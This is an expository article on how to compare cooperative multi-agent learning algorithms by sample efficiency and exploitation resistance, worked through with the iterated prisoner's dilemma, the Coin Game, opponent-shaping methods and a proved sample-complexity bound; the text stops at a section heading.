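# Sample efficiency and exploitation resistance as criteria for comparing cooperative learning algorithms

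## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the two criteria

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone acts selfishly than when everyone cooperates. For example, two fleets that share a fishery each earn more by catching more, but if both do so, they lose the fishery. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in this field use social dilemmas to test whether self-interested learners can arrive at cooperation without outside help. Ordinary learning algorithms mostly do not. Since 2017, researchers have tried to improve on them with a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which each agent takes account of how the others learn.

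Two criteria for choosing among these methods are sample efficiency, which is how little experience a method needs before it works, and exploitation resistance, which is how well it limits how much other agents can take advantage of it. Both are easiest to understand in the small game where most of the research began.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. The row player's payoff comes first:

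| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are the ones used in a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

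Other papers use other numbers, but the dilemma depends only on their order. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) splits that order into greed (5 > 3) and fear (1 > 0). In the iterated game, where the same two players meet for many rounds, mutual cooperation must also give the pair a higher total reward than one player exploiting the other, here 6 against 5. Otherwise the pair could do better by taking turns defecting.

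Repetition matters because a player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, some of which are cooperative.

Three strategies serve as landmarks. Always cooperate and always defect are what they sound like. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other player's previous move. Over a match of 20 rounds, the row strategy earns these averages per round:

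| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 0.95 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat loses only one round to a defector. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) attribute its popularity partly to the incentive it creates, because a partner who knows it is facing tit-for-tat does best by cooperating.

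### Policies, returns and gradient learning

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy for this game that remembers one round needs five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For "always defect", all five are 0, and for "always cooperate", all five are 1. Tit-for-tat has a 1 for the first round and for the two outcomes in which the other player cooperated, and a 0 for the other two.

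An agent's return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. A gradient learner starts from an arbitrary policy, estimates which small change to it would raise the return fastest, makes that change, and continues playing. A round is one simultaneous choice of actions, a match is a series of rounds played with fixed policies, and a lifetime is a series of matches, with the agents learning between them.

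A naive learner improves its own return while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) write this as an update rule in which each player follows the gradient of its own return, holding the other player's parameters at their current values. If the other player is also learning, those values are out of date once both players update.

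### Why two naive learners end in defection

Take two agents with no memory at all. One cooperates with probability x, the other with probability y. The first agent's average payoff per round is

V = 3xy + 0·x(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

With y fixed, the slope of V in x is −1 − y, which lies between −1 and −2, so cooperating less always looks like an improvement.

Suppose both agents start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, where each earns 2.25, and each update changes an agent's probability by a tenth of the slope of its expected payoff. The slope is −1.5, so each agent lowers its probability to 0.35. This would have raised the agent's payoff to about 2.48 if its partner had not changed, but because both changed, each now earns about 1.93. Two more updates lower the probabilities to 0.215 and then 0.09, and the payoffs to 1.60 and then 1.27. The fourth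 takes both agents to zero, where they stay and earn 1 each. Each update would have raised an agent's payoff against a stationary partner, but lowered both payoffs because the agents updated together. Cooperating raises the partner's payoff by at least 3 points and lowers the agent's own by at most 2, but the naive gradient includes only the effect on the agent's own payoff.

Memory often does not help agents cooperate, even though it makes retaliation possible. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show why in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Their agents have two probabilities: the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and the chance after the partner defects. The difference between the two, r, measures how strongly an agent responds to its partner. In their game, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. If an agent cooperates more often,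 its partner's rate of cooperation rises by the partner's r times as much. The agent therefore loses c and gains br for each extra act, so cooperating more benefits it only if the partner's r is above c/b.

In most of their simulations c/b is one half, so the partner has to be at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Only one partner in eight is that responsive if the two probabilities are drawn uniformly at random. Against any less responsive partner, the gradient pushes both of the learner's probabilities down. Once both are near zero, so is the learner's r, and its partner has no reason to start cooperating either.

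Experiments with pairs of learners support this. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners finished at −1.98 per round, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2. Lerer and Peysakhovich favoured cooperation by starting their learners as if both had just cooperated. Even so, cooperation emerged reliably only when they had cut the temptation to defect so far that cooperating was the better move in every round, which means the game was no longer a dilemma.

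For agents without memory there is also a proof. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive an equation for the average change in an agent's chance of cooperating, x. For episodes of two rounds it reads

dx/dt = −4αc·x²(1 − x)²,

where α is the learning rate and c is the gain from defecting. The right-hand side is never positive, and the population ends in pure defection, whether agents keep their partners through an episode or change them after every round.

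Selfish learners do not always end up in mutual defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) examines Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. It proves that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can move from always defecting to cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the last round. The proof assumes that the initial values are optimistic about cooperating and that both players use a single table. Wolfe and Plotkin found that a population of 2,500 gradient learners settled on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat if their learning rates differed enough, but went to always defect if the rates were equal. An isolated pair still defected, even with noise added to its updates. Mutual defection is therefore still the usual outcome for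 two naive gradient learners, and the one a cooperative algorithm has to improve on.

### The Coin Game

In the matrix game, an agent cooperates by picking the action labelled "cooperate". Few real situations have such labels, and Lerer and Peysakhovich designed the Coin Game to remove them. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for stepping on any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. If both players grab everything, each gains 1 point for every coin it takes and loses 2 for about half the coins the other takes, so both average zero.

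Lerer and Peysakhovich's results show that this is the same dilemma. They trained a selfish agent on its own points and a cooperative agent on the sum of both players' points. The selfish agent learned to take every coin, and the cooperative agent learned to take only its own. Two cooperative agents scored 68 each, and two selfish agents scored 2 each. When a selfish agent met a cooperative one, the selfish agent scored 109 and the cooperative agent scored −56. These four scores rank in the same order as the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

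Learning is harder in the coin game than in the matrix game. No single step is a defection, so cooperating takes a sequence of moves, and an agent has to learn to reach coins while it learns which ones to leave. The policy is now a neural network, and the agent can only estimate its return from play, whereas a formula gives the exact return in the matrix game. Memory also matters more, because an agent that sees only the current board cannot tell who took which coin earlier and so cannot reciprocate. Raw scores from different papers are rarely comparable because versions of the game differ. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a 5 × 5 board and games of about 500 steps, while Lee and colleagues used a 3 × 3 board with edges that wrap around and episodes of 16 steps.

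### Shaping another agent's learning

Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour or updates to steer what another learning agent learns to do. An agent that does this is called a shaper. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) explains the idea with an example of two agents that begin by playing at random, which can be worked through numerically using the payoffs above.

Suppose a shaper and a naive learner each cooperate half the time, regardless of what happened before. In a given round, the learner earns 3 on average by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. It earns an average of 2.25 in the next round either way. Over the two rounds, defecting therefore earns 5.25 and cooperating 3.75, so the learner drifts towards defection.

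If the shaper instead defects every time the learner has just defected, and nothing else changes, the round after a defection is worth only 0.5 to the learner. The value of defecting over the two rounds falls to 3.5, while cooperating is still worth 3.75, so the learner's gradient now points towards cooperation. If the shaper also cooperates every time the learner has just cooperated, its responses match those of tit-for-tat, and the value of cooperating rises to 5.5.

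A naive learner in the shaper's place would also have learned to defect more after a defection. But it would have learned to defect more after cooperation too, because it assumes its partner's policy is fixed, and against a partner that plays at random both changes increase its reward. The shaper gives up the gain from defecting more after cooperation to influence what its partner learns. When Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of shapers, most pairs learned tit-for-tat, although the learning rule does not specify that strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this surprised the researchers.

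Shaping can also be used to exploit the other learner. In the tournament by Lee and colleagues, one shaper met a naive learner over lifetimes of 50 matches. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%. The researchers then replayed each lifetime with the shaper using its final policy from the first match on. The learner now cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how the shaper's policy changed over the lifetime, not only on the final policy. The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90, which is less than the learner would have earned by always defecting.

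### Two criteria, and why one is not enough

Sample efficiency is how little interaction with the environment an algorithm needs to reach a stated level of performance. Exploitation resistance is how well an agent keeps others from profiting at its expense, given a stated definition and set of opponents. Researchers measure each in several ways, but the landmark strategies show that neither criterion is sufficient by itself.

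Always defecting does well on both criteria. The two memoryless learners reached this strategy in four updates, and no opponent can push it below 1 point per round. But it also earns only 1 point per round against a copy of itself, when mutual cooperation would earn 3. An algorithm that quickly and safely learns to defect has not solved the dilemma, so the stated level of performance has to include cooperation with willing partners.

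Always cooperating meets that demand and takes no longer to learn. If the two memoryless agents use gradient ascent on the sum of their payoffs, the slope in x becomes 3 − 2y, which is at least 1. From the same start and with the same step size, both agents again reach full cooperation in four updates. The learned strategy earns 3 against a copy of itself and 0 against a defector.

Exploitation resistance differs from winning, because an agent can trail its opponent slightly in every match and still lose almost nothing to exploitation. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent, and against always defect it finishes slightly behind, 0.95 to 1.2. The shaper that ranked first in Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament lost six of its eight pairings. They point out that winning a match by 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3.

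Policies that do tolerably on both counts exist, but they take more work to build. Lerer and Peysakhovich scored three for the Coin Game. The last column below is the policy's score against a defector, minus what a defector would have scored in its place:

| Policy | Score with a copy | Loss to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 |

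The approximate tit-for-tat keeps most of the cooperative score and loses to a defector a little over a quarter of what always cooperate loses. The agent first has to learn both of the other policies, in training runs of 40,000 games. During play, whenever its partner departs from the cooperative policy, it simulates many continuations of the game to estimate how much the partner gained, then defects for long enough to cancel the gain. Whether those simulated games should count as experience depends on how one measures sample efficiency.

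## Measuring sample efficiency

The approximate tit-for-tat agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich built for the Coin Game is sample-efficient if we count only the match, but not if we also count its training and simulations. Its two training runs total about 40 million steps, and it simulates additional games during a match.

Measuring sample efficiency therefore requires choosing a unit, deciding whether play before deployment counts, and setting the level of performance at which counting stops. Researchers have made these choices differently, and the differences are sometimes large enough to reverse a comparison.

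### Choosing a unit

A round, or a step in a grid game, is the unit closest to the ordinary sense of experience, and the number of rounds does not depend on anyone's hardware. LOQA, a shaper that works through estimates of its opponent's returns, is easy to count this way. Aghajohari and colleagues trained it in the prisoner's dilemma for 4,500 iterations, each with 2,048 games of 50 rounds played side by side:

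4,500 × 2,048 × 50 ≈ 461 million rounds.

(The caption under the picture of the trained policy gives 7,000 iterations, which would make 717 million rounds.) Because LOQA trains against itself, each round gives experience to two players, so the count could arguably be doubled. The run took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly half a million rounds per second. An opponent playing one round per second would need more than 14 years to play as many.

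Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, introduced SHAPER, a network that learns to shape over whole lifetimes. It is trained by a form of artificial evolution. In each generation, the program scores many slightly altered copies of the network, called candidates, and moves the network towards the ones that did well. For their prisoner's dilemma tournament, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 candidates, 1,000 generations, 10 opponents per candidate, and lifetimes of 50 matches of 20 rounds, for a total of 10 billion rounds. Lee and colleagues note that the original paper lists 5,000 generations and uses lifetimes of 100 matches of 100 rounds. With everything else unchanged, those settings would raise the total fiftyfold.

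M-FOS trains on the prisoner's dilemma without playing any rounds. According to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the paper that introduced the method, M-FOS learns in a game whose every step is a whole episode of the underlying game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it picks a complete policy at each step, and a formula returns the exact payoff of that policy against the opponent's. Lee and colleagues trained it for 1,024 updates of 4,096 lifetimes with 100 matches each, which makes 419 million steps. This is slightly below LOQA's total, but it counts steps rather than rounds. If sampled matches of 20 rounds replaced the formula, the same training would take 8.4 billion rounds, and the payoffs would be noisy. The Coin Game has no such formula, so M-FOS has to play rounds there.

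The table also includes DUOS, the shaper that won the prisoner's dilemma tournament. DUOS learns a rule for updating its policy after each match. Its row covers only the first stage of training.

| Method and game | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA, prisoner's dilemma | 4,500 iterations × 2,048 games × 50 rounds | 461 million rounds |
| DUOS, prisoner's dilemma | 800 updates × 4 opponent types × 128 lifetimes × 100 matches × 20 rounds | 819 million rounds |
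| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | 1,000 candidates × 1,000 generations × 10 opponents × 50 matches × 20 rounds | 10 billion rounds |
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | 1,024 updates × 4,096 lifetimes × 100 matches | 419 million policy choices |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | 1,000 updates × 512 games × 16 episodes × 16 steps | 131 million steps |

These totals are the training budgets the researchers set for each method. Any of the methods may have reached its final level well before the end of training, so a budget is an upper limit on the experience a method needed, provided that the training worked.

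Counting gradient updates is a poor substitute for counting rounds. LOQA makes 4,500 iterations, each using 102,400 rounds, while M-FOS makes 1,024 updates, each using 409,600 policy choices. A researcher can nearly always reduce the number of updates by playing more games before each one. Updates also differ in what they involve. POLA, which looks ahead to the opponent's next learning step, solves a small optimisation problem inside each update, taking up to 5,000 inner steps in Lee and colleagues' version. SHAPER does not use the gradient of its return at all.

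Lifetimes are a natural unit for methods that learn across lifetimes, but they vary in size too. Lee and colleagues compared versions of DUOS and M-FOS trained for self-play and counted the self-play lifetimes. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS used about 2.8 million lifetimes, 11 times as many as the 256,000 DUOS used. DUOS used more rounds, however, because its lifetimes contain 512 million rounds in total and the M-FOS lifetimes contain none. In the Coin Game, where a lifetime is the same size for both, DUOS used 243,200 lifetimes and M-FOS about 900, or about 32 billion steps against 118 million.

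### Meta-training and deployment

Most of the totals above come from meta-training, the training across many lifetimes that an agent completes before deployment. A lifetime in Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament lasts 50 matches of 20 rounds, or 1,000 rounds. SHAPER starts the tournament after 10 billion rounds of meta-training, while a naive learner starts with none and learns only as it plays, a difference that a table of scores doesn't show.

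Whether the preparation should count depends on how often the agent will use it. If meta-training costs M rounds, each new opponent costs D further rounds, and the agent meets N opponents, the cost per opponent is

M/N + D.

M dominates when the agent meets a single opponent, but for a product that meets millions of opponents, M is negligible and only D matters. The formula assumes that what the agent learned in meta-training still applies to the opponents it meets, which is least certain when N is large and the opponents are varied.

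Reciprocator shows how large D can be. It is an online learner with no meta-training, and it adds to its own reward a term tied to the opponent's returns. Before each update, Lee and colleagues gave it 2,048 practice matches of 20 rounds against a copy of the opponent's current policy. That is 40,960 unscored rounds per update, or about 2 million over a lifetime in which only 1,000 rounds count towards its score. By the formula, Reciprocator's total exceeds SHAPER's 10 billion upfront rounds after about 5,000 opponents, though this comparison ignores how well each method plays after training.

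Those practice matches also require privileged information, because the learner must have the opponent's policy to practise against it. M-FOS and the naive learner in the same tournament also receive the opponent's policy after every match. An agent without this help has to estimate the policy from what it sees. DUOS, for example, uses the 20 rounds of the last match, in which some of the five situations may not have come up. A low count of rounds can therefore mean that a method learns quickly or that it was given information other methods had to estimate, so the count should be reported with the information each method had.

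The self-play versions of DUOS and M-FOS differ in how many samples they need during training and during deployment. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS comes close to mutual cooperation from the first match of a lifetime. DUOS starts each lifetime with a random policy and settles on cooperation by the ninth or tenth match, after about 200 rounds. M-FOS is clearly faster during deployment, but it has trained for 11 times as many lifetimes. It also starts with a learned policy, whereas DUOS starts with only a learned rule for changing its policy.

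In the Coin Game, M-FOS again earns a steady reward from the start, while DUOS stays near zero for several episodes and passes M-FOS after the tenth. Their averages over 16 episodes are nearly equal, at 0.075 points per step for DUOS and 0.073 for M-FOS, so the average does not show that M-FOS is better for short encounters and DUOS for long ones.

### Deciding what counts as success

Two formulas cover most published results. Let J(n) be an agent's performance after n units of experience. The time to a threshold θ is

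T(θ) = the smallest n for which J(n) ≥ θ.

The average return over a lifetime of K matches is

R(K) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_K) / K,

where V_k is the agent's average payoff per round in match k. T(θ) measures only when an agent becomes good enough. R(K) also includes what the agent earned while it was learning, and how good it became afterwards.

The two can disagree, and each can disagree with itself when θ or K changes. Suppose that learner A earns 1 point per round for 5 matches and 2.5 from then on, and learner B earns 1 point for 20 matches and 3 from then on:

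| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches before it reaches 2.4 | 5 | 20 |
| Matches before it reaches 2.8 | never | 20 |
| Average over 10 matches | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Average over 50 matches | 2.35 | 2.20 |
| Average over 100 matches | 2.43 | 2.60 |

A learns more efficiently at the lower threshold and over the shorter lifetimes, and B does at the higher threshold and over the longest. Lee and colleagues saw similar changes in ranking when they scored their tournaments after both 10 and 50 matches. An early version of the DUOS rule, from before its training against exploiters, placed third in the prisoner's dilemma after 10 matches and first after 50. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, it fell from second to fourth.

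A lifetime can also end before a method has begun to work. In Reciprocator's own paper, its shaping in the Coin Game appears after about 25 episodes, but the tournament's lifetimes last only 16. Reciprocator came last in the tournament's Coin Game, a result Lee and colleagues flag for this reason, among others. That ranking is weak evidence of how well it would do with more time.

A measure can avoid depending on a single K by averaging over several. DUOS trains for the mean of its average returns over 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. Early policies count in all four averages and late ones only in the last, so the policy an agent starts with has 16 times the weight of the one it ends with. The first 11 of the 101 policies in a lifetime have 44% of the total weight. Favoring speed in this way is reasonable, but another researcher could defend different horizons and might get a different ranking.

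Time to threshold has its own weakness, because it records only the first time a learning curve crosses the threshold. Learning curves are noisy, so an agent may cross by luck and fall back. The decline can also be systematic. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that after LOQA has learned to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma, its training games turn into unbroken cooperation. The agent then sees few defections and becomes less likely to retaliate. Time to threshold would count that run as a success even if the final policy were easy to exploit. Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold for a set number of further evaluations would guard against both problems.

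Runs that never reach the threshold also complicate the measurement, because averaging only the successful runs makes an unreliable method look fast. Suppose that one run in three succeeds and each takes n rounds. A user who repeats the training until it works will need 3n rounds on average. Lee and colleagues obtained LOQA's published prisoner's dilemma policy on one of three seeds (runs with different random numbers) using the settings in the paper, and on none of three using those in the released code. If the true rate were one in three, a working LOQA policy would take about 1.4 billion rounds on average instead of 461 million. Three seeds are too few to estimate the rate, but they show that a single run's total can understate the rounds needed to get a working policy.

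### LOQA's grid-size experiment

The most careful use of thresholds in this field is an experiment in which Aghajohari and colleagues enlarged the Coin Game's board. On a larger board the coins are further away, so cooperation and retaliation both take longer sequences of moves, and an agent that moves at random is less likely to stumble on either. They trained LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on boards from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, with three seeds for each combination, and recorded when each run first met each of three paired thresholds:

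| Threshold | Return against each other | Return against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.05 | at least −1.2 |
| Medium | at least 0.1 | at least −0.5 |
| Strong | at least 0.2 | at least −0.2 |

A run has to satisfy both columns. A policy like tit-for-tat can do this, but always cooperate and always defect cannot. Requiring both builds a basic test of exploitation into the measure of efficiency. However, always defect is only one opponent, and a policy that resists it may still be exploited by a more sophisticated one.

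The returns in the table are normalised because agents collect fewer coins per step on a larger board, which would make a fixed threshold harder to reach for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Aghajohari and colleagues multiply each return by the greatest possible distance between an agent and a coin. The board wraps around at its edges, so this distance is the number of moves from the centre to a corner, which is 2 on the 3 × 3 board, 4 on the 5 × 5 and 6 on the 7 × 7. The strong threshold of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a raw return of 0.1 points per step on the smallest board and about 0.03 on the largest.

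This correction is approximate because the greatest distance triples from the smallest board to the largest, while the average distance to a random cell grows only about 2.6 times. The threshold therefore becomes slightly easier to pass as the board grows. The strong threshold is also less demanding than its name suggests. On the 3 × 3 board, two agents that always cooperate average 0.35 points per step, and a pair could pass with less than a third of that.

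All of the LOQA runs passed the strong threshold on boards up to 6 × 6, and two of the three passed on the 7 × 7 board. No POLA or M-FOS run passed it on any board larger than 3 × 3. LOQA was at least ten times faster at every threshold. Pass rates at the weak and medium thresholds barely distinguish the methods, because Aghajohari and colleagues chose those thresholds so that every method would pass. They set the strong threshold high because they had seen LOQA reach much higher returns than the other methods on large boards, so the gap in returns is better evidence than the number of passes.

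The speeds are in wall-clock time on identical hardware. Aghajohari and colleagues chose this measure because a "step" means different things in LOQA and POLA. One POLA step contains many steps of inner optimisation, so counting steps would have made POLA look better. Wall-clock time fairly measures how long a user has to wait, but it is a measure of computation, and readers cannot work out from it how much experience each method used.

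An algorithm can train quickly and still need many games, because a graphics processor runs thousands of games at once and a larger batch often adds little time. For this experiment, Aghajohari and colleagues raised LOQA's batch from 512 games to 2,048 to reduce noise. With games of 50 steps, that is 102,400 steps of play per iteration. LOQA saves time mainly because it does not differentiate through the opponent's learning steps, and that saving does not show whether it needs more or fewer games than POLA. In slow environments, such as those with human partners or physical machines, training time would depend mostly on the number of games and very little on the processor's speed.

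The conditions were also not quite equal. POLA and M-FOS kept the settings from their public code on every board, while LOQA had the larger batch and settings already known to work on the 3 × 3 board. LOQA runs had up to 2 hours and POLA runs up to 10, which favours POLA, but a run that fails within 10 hours might still succeed in 20. The result supports the claim that only LOQA learned strong reciprocity on larger boards with these settings and limits, but not the broader claim that LOQA scales and the others do not.

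Aghajohari and colleagues give two training times for LOQA on the ordinary 3 × 3 game. In the main text, it is 2 hours with a batch of 8,192 games, compared with 8 hours for POLA. In the appendix, it is 15 minutes with a batch of 512 and 6,000 iterations. They also say there that they cut the batch to 512 to run ten seeds faster, so the two times may come from different runs. But the main text gives 2 hours as the time for the results from those same ten seeds. LOQA is 4 times as fast as POLA if the 2-hour figure is right, and 32 times as fast if the 15-minute figure is. Training used 154 million steps at the smaller batch size, and 2.5 billion at the larger if the number of iterations was the same.

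Khan and colleagues found the Coin Game inadequate for studying interactions that extend over time. A larger board lengthens the path to each coin, but it does not by itself require an agent to track a long history with its partner. Learning quickly on large boards is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm would learn quickly in games that require tracking such a history.

### A proved bound

The measurements above come from particular runs, whereas a sample complexity is a proved bound on the number of interactions an algorithm needs to come within a stated error with a stated probability. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived what they believe was the first such bound for an opponent-shaping method. They analysed R-FOS, a simplified version of M-FOS that stores its estimates in a table rather than a neural network.

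R-FOS plays the same larger game as M-FOS, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next match. The state before each move, called the meta-state, is either the policies all players used in the previous match or the record of their past play. The opponents are naive learners, so the analysis does not cover two shapers playing each other.

There are infinitely many policies, and a table needs a finite number of rows, so the first step is to round every policy to the nearest point on a grid. In a game with S situations and A actions, Fung and colleagues represent a policy by its table of S × A estimated values, each between 0 and 1. If neighbouring grid points are a distance λ apart, the number of policies on the grid is at most

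P = (2√(SA)/λ + 1)^(SA).

For all n players together, there are nSA values to round, and the number of combinations is at most

C = (2√(nSA)/λ + 1)^(nSA).

The number of values is in the exponent because each one adds a dimension to the grid.

R-FOS then runs a standard algorithm called R-max on this finite problem. R-max counts how often it has tried each move in each meta-state. Until it has tried a combination m times, it assigns that combination the maximum possible reward, which leads it to explore combinations that might be valuable. After m tries, it replaces that reward with the average of what it observed and recomputes its best plan, so it no longer revisits the combination just to explore it.

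An existing theorem covers R-max in any finite problem of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy is within ε of the best possible on all but about

C²P / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

moves, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next match's reward relative to this one's. The number of meta-states enters squared because there are more of them to visit, and because each needs more visits before the estimates of what follows it are reliable. Substituting for C and P gives a bound that is exponential in the number of situations, actions and players.

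The last step accounts for the rounding. Fung and colleagues assume that small changes in the policies cause only small changes in the rewards and in what the opponents do next. The best plan on the grid is then close to the best plan overall, and the gap shrinks in proportion to the grid's spacing. A smaller gap requires a finer grid, which raises the bound steeply. The assumption is also doubtful for some learners. For example, a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can switch actions after a tiny change in its estimates.

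With a coarse spacing of 0.5, a single round of two-player matching pennies has one situation and two actions, so C is 6,561, P is about 44, and C²P is about 1.9 billion. At the same spacing, the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory has five situations and two actions, so C²P is about 10⁶² before dividing by the error terms.

When the meta-state is the record of past play, C takes a simpler form. Over h steps of history with n players, the number of possible records is (SA)^(nh). In matching pennies SA = 2 and n = 2, so there are 2^(2h) = 4^h records: each step adds one of two choices by each of two players, and so multiplies the number by 4. Because the bound contains the square of this number, it grows as 16^h, and one more step of history multiplies it by 16. (One theorem in the main text prints the exponent without the factor of 2 that the squaring produces, but the appendix includes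 it.)

Fung and colleagues tested this prediction in matching pennies with single-round matches. The version of R-FOS that takes policies as its meta-state needed a table too large for memory even in this game, so they tested the version that uses past play. They simplified it further by letting R-FOS see only the most recent h steps and choose heads or tails instead of a whole policy. With three seeds each, the reward curves levelled off after about 16³, 16⁴ and 16⁵ episodes (roughly 4,000, 66,000 and 1 million) for h = 2, 3 and 4, matching the predicted factor of 16 for each added step of history.

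The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Fung and colleagues put the number of meta-states in the simplified version at 2^h. If that is right, the theorem predicts a factor of 4 per step, far below the measured 16. It predicts 16 only if the window holds both players' moves, which makes 4^h meta-states. The design of R-max may also have produced some of the pattern. R-max does not use its observations of a combination until it has tried that combination m times, so the choice of m largely determines when it can start to improve. If the experimenters raised m in proportion to the number of meta-states, following the theory, the curves would have to shift by about the square of that number, however hard the opponent was to shape. Three values of h, read from curves on a logarithmic scale, are also too few to determine a growth rate precisely.

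Even with a perfect match, the bound would still be only an upper bound. It guarantees that R-FOS needs no more than a certain amount of experience, but R-FOS or another algorithm might need far less. To show that shaping inherently requires a lot of experience, someone would have to prove a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. Upper bounds also cannot show which of two methods is faster, since the faster method may have the looser bound. The bound also differs from a time to threshold, because it limits the total number of moves on which the policy is poor, and those moves need not all come at the beginning.

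M-FOS shows how loose the bound can be. Lee and colleagues trained it on the prisoner's dilemma with 419 million policy choices, and it reproduced the published result against a naive learner on both seeds they checked. The grid calculation for the same game gives 10⁶². Unlike the table in R-FOS, a neural network treats similar policies similarly, so it does not have to visit each one.

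## Testing a trained policy for exploitation

Once training stops, a policy is fixed, so an opponent can respond to it but not change it. An opponent can also exploit an agent that is still learning by steering what it learns, but detecting this requires separate tests. Even for a fixed policy, the test result depends on how exploitation is defined, and there are at least three reasonable definitions.

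### Three definitions

Let U(π, σ) be the average payoff per round of a policy π against an opponent σ, and W(π, σ) the opponent's average payoff in the same match. The security value is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, define it in a form equivalent to

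v = max over π of [ min over σ of U(π, σ) ].

The inner minimization finds the opponent that hurts a given policy most, and the outer maximization picks the policy that does best against its worst opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the security value is 1 point per round, which a player can guarantee by always defecting. No policy can guarantee more, because no policy earns more than 1 point per round against an opponent that always defects. In games with more than two players, Powers and colleagues assume that the others can coordinate against the player.

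With R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, here 3, the three definitions are:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Security loss | U(π, σ) < v |
| Trailing | U(π, σ) < W(π, σ) |
| Profitable exploitation | U(π, σ) < R < W(π, σ) |

A policy with a security loss would have scored higher by defecting in every round, regardless of its opponent's moves. Trailing the opponent matters mainly when the players are competing for rank. In profitable exploitation, the opponent earns more than it would from mutual cooperation, so it has a reason to keep exploiting the policy.

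The following matches last 20 rounds. The policies include a forgiving tit-for-tat, which cooperates a third of the time after a defection, and tit-for-two-tats, which defects only if its opponent defected in both of the last two rounds.

| Policy | Opponent | Policy earns | Opponent earns | Exploited by which definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 0.95 | 1.20 | Security loss, trailing |
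| Tit-for-two-tats | Always defect | 0.90 | 1.40 | Security loss, trailing |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | Always defect | 0.63 | 2.47 | Security loss, trailing |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0 | 5.00 | All three |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defects every other round | 1.50 | 4.00 | Trailing, profitable exploitation |

An opponent that defects every other round can exploit tit-for-two-tats without ever triggering retaliation. The opponent alternates between payoffs of 5 and 3, while tit-for-two-tats gets 0 and 3. Testing against a constant defector would not reveal this, because tit-for-two-tats loses only the first two rounds to it. A test based on security loss would also miss it, because tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5 against the alternating opponent, which is above its security value of 1.

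With these payoffs, any policy that has a security loss or suffers profitable exploitation is also trailing. The table shows that a policy can have a security loss without suffering profitable exploitation, and vice versa. Anyone who claims that a policy "is not exploited" therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

### The usual panel of opponents

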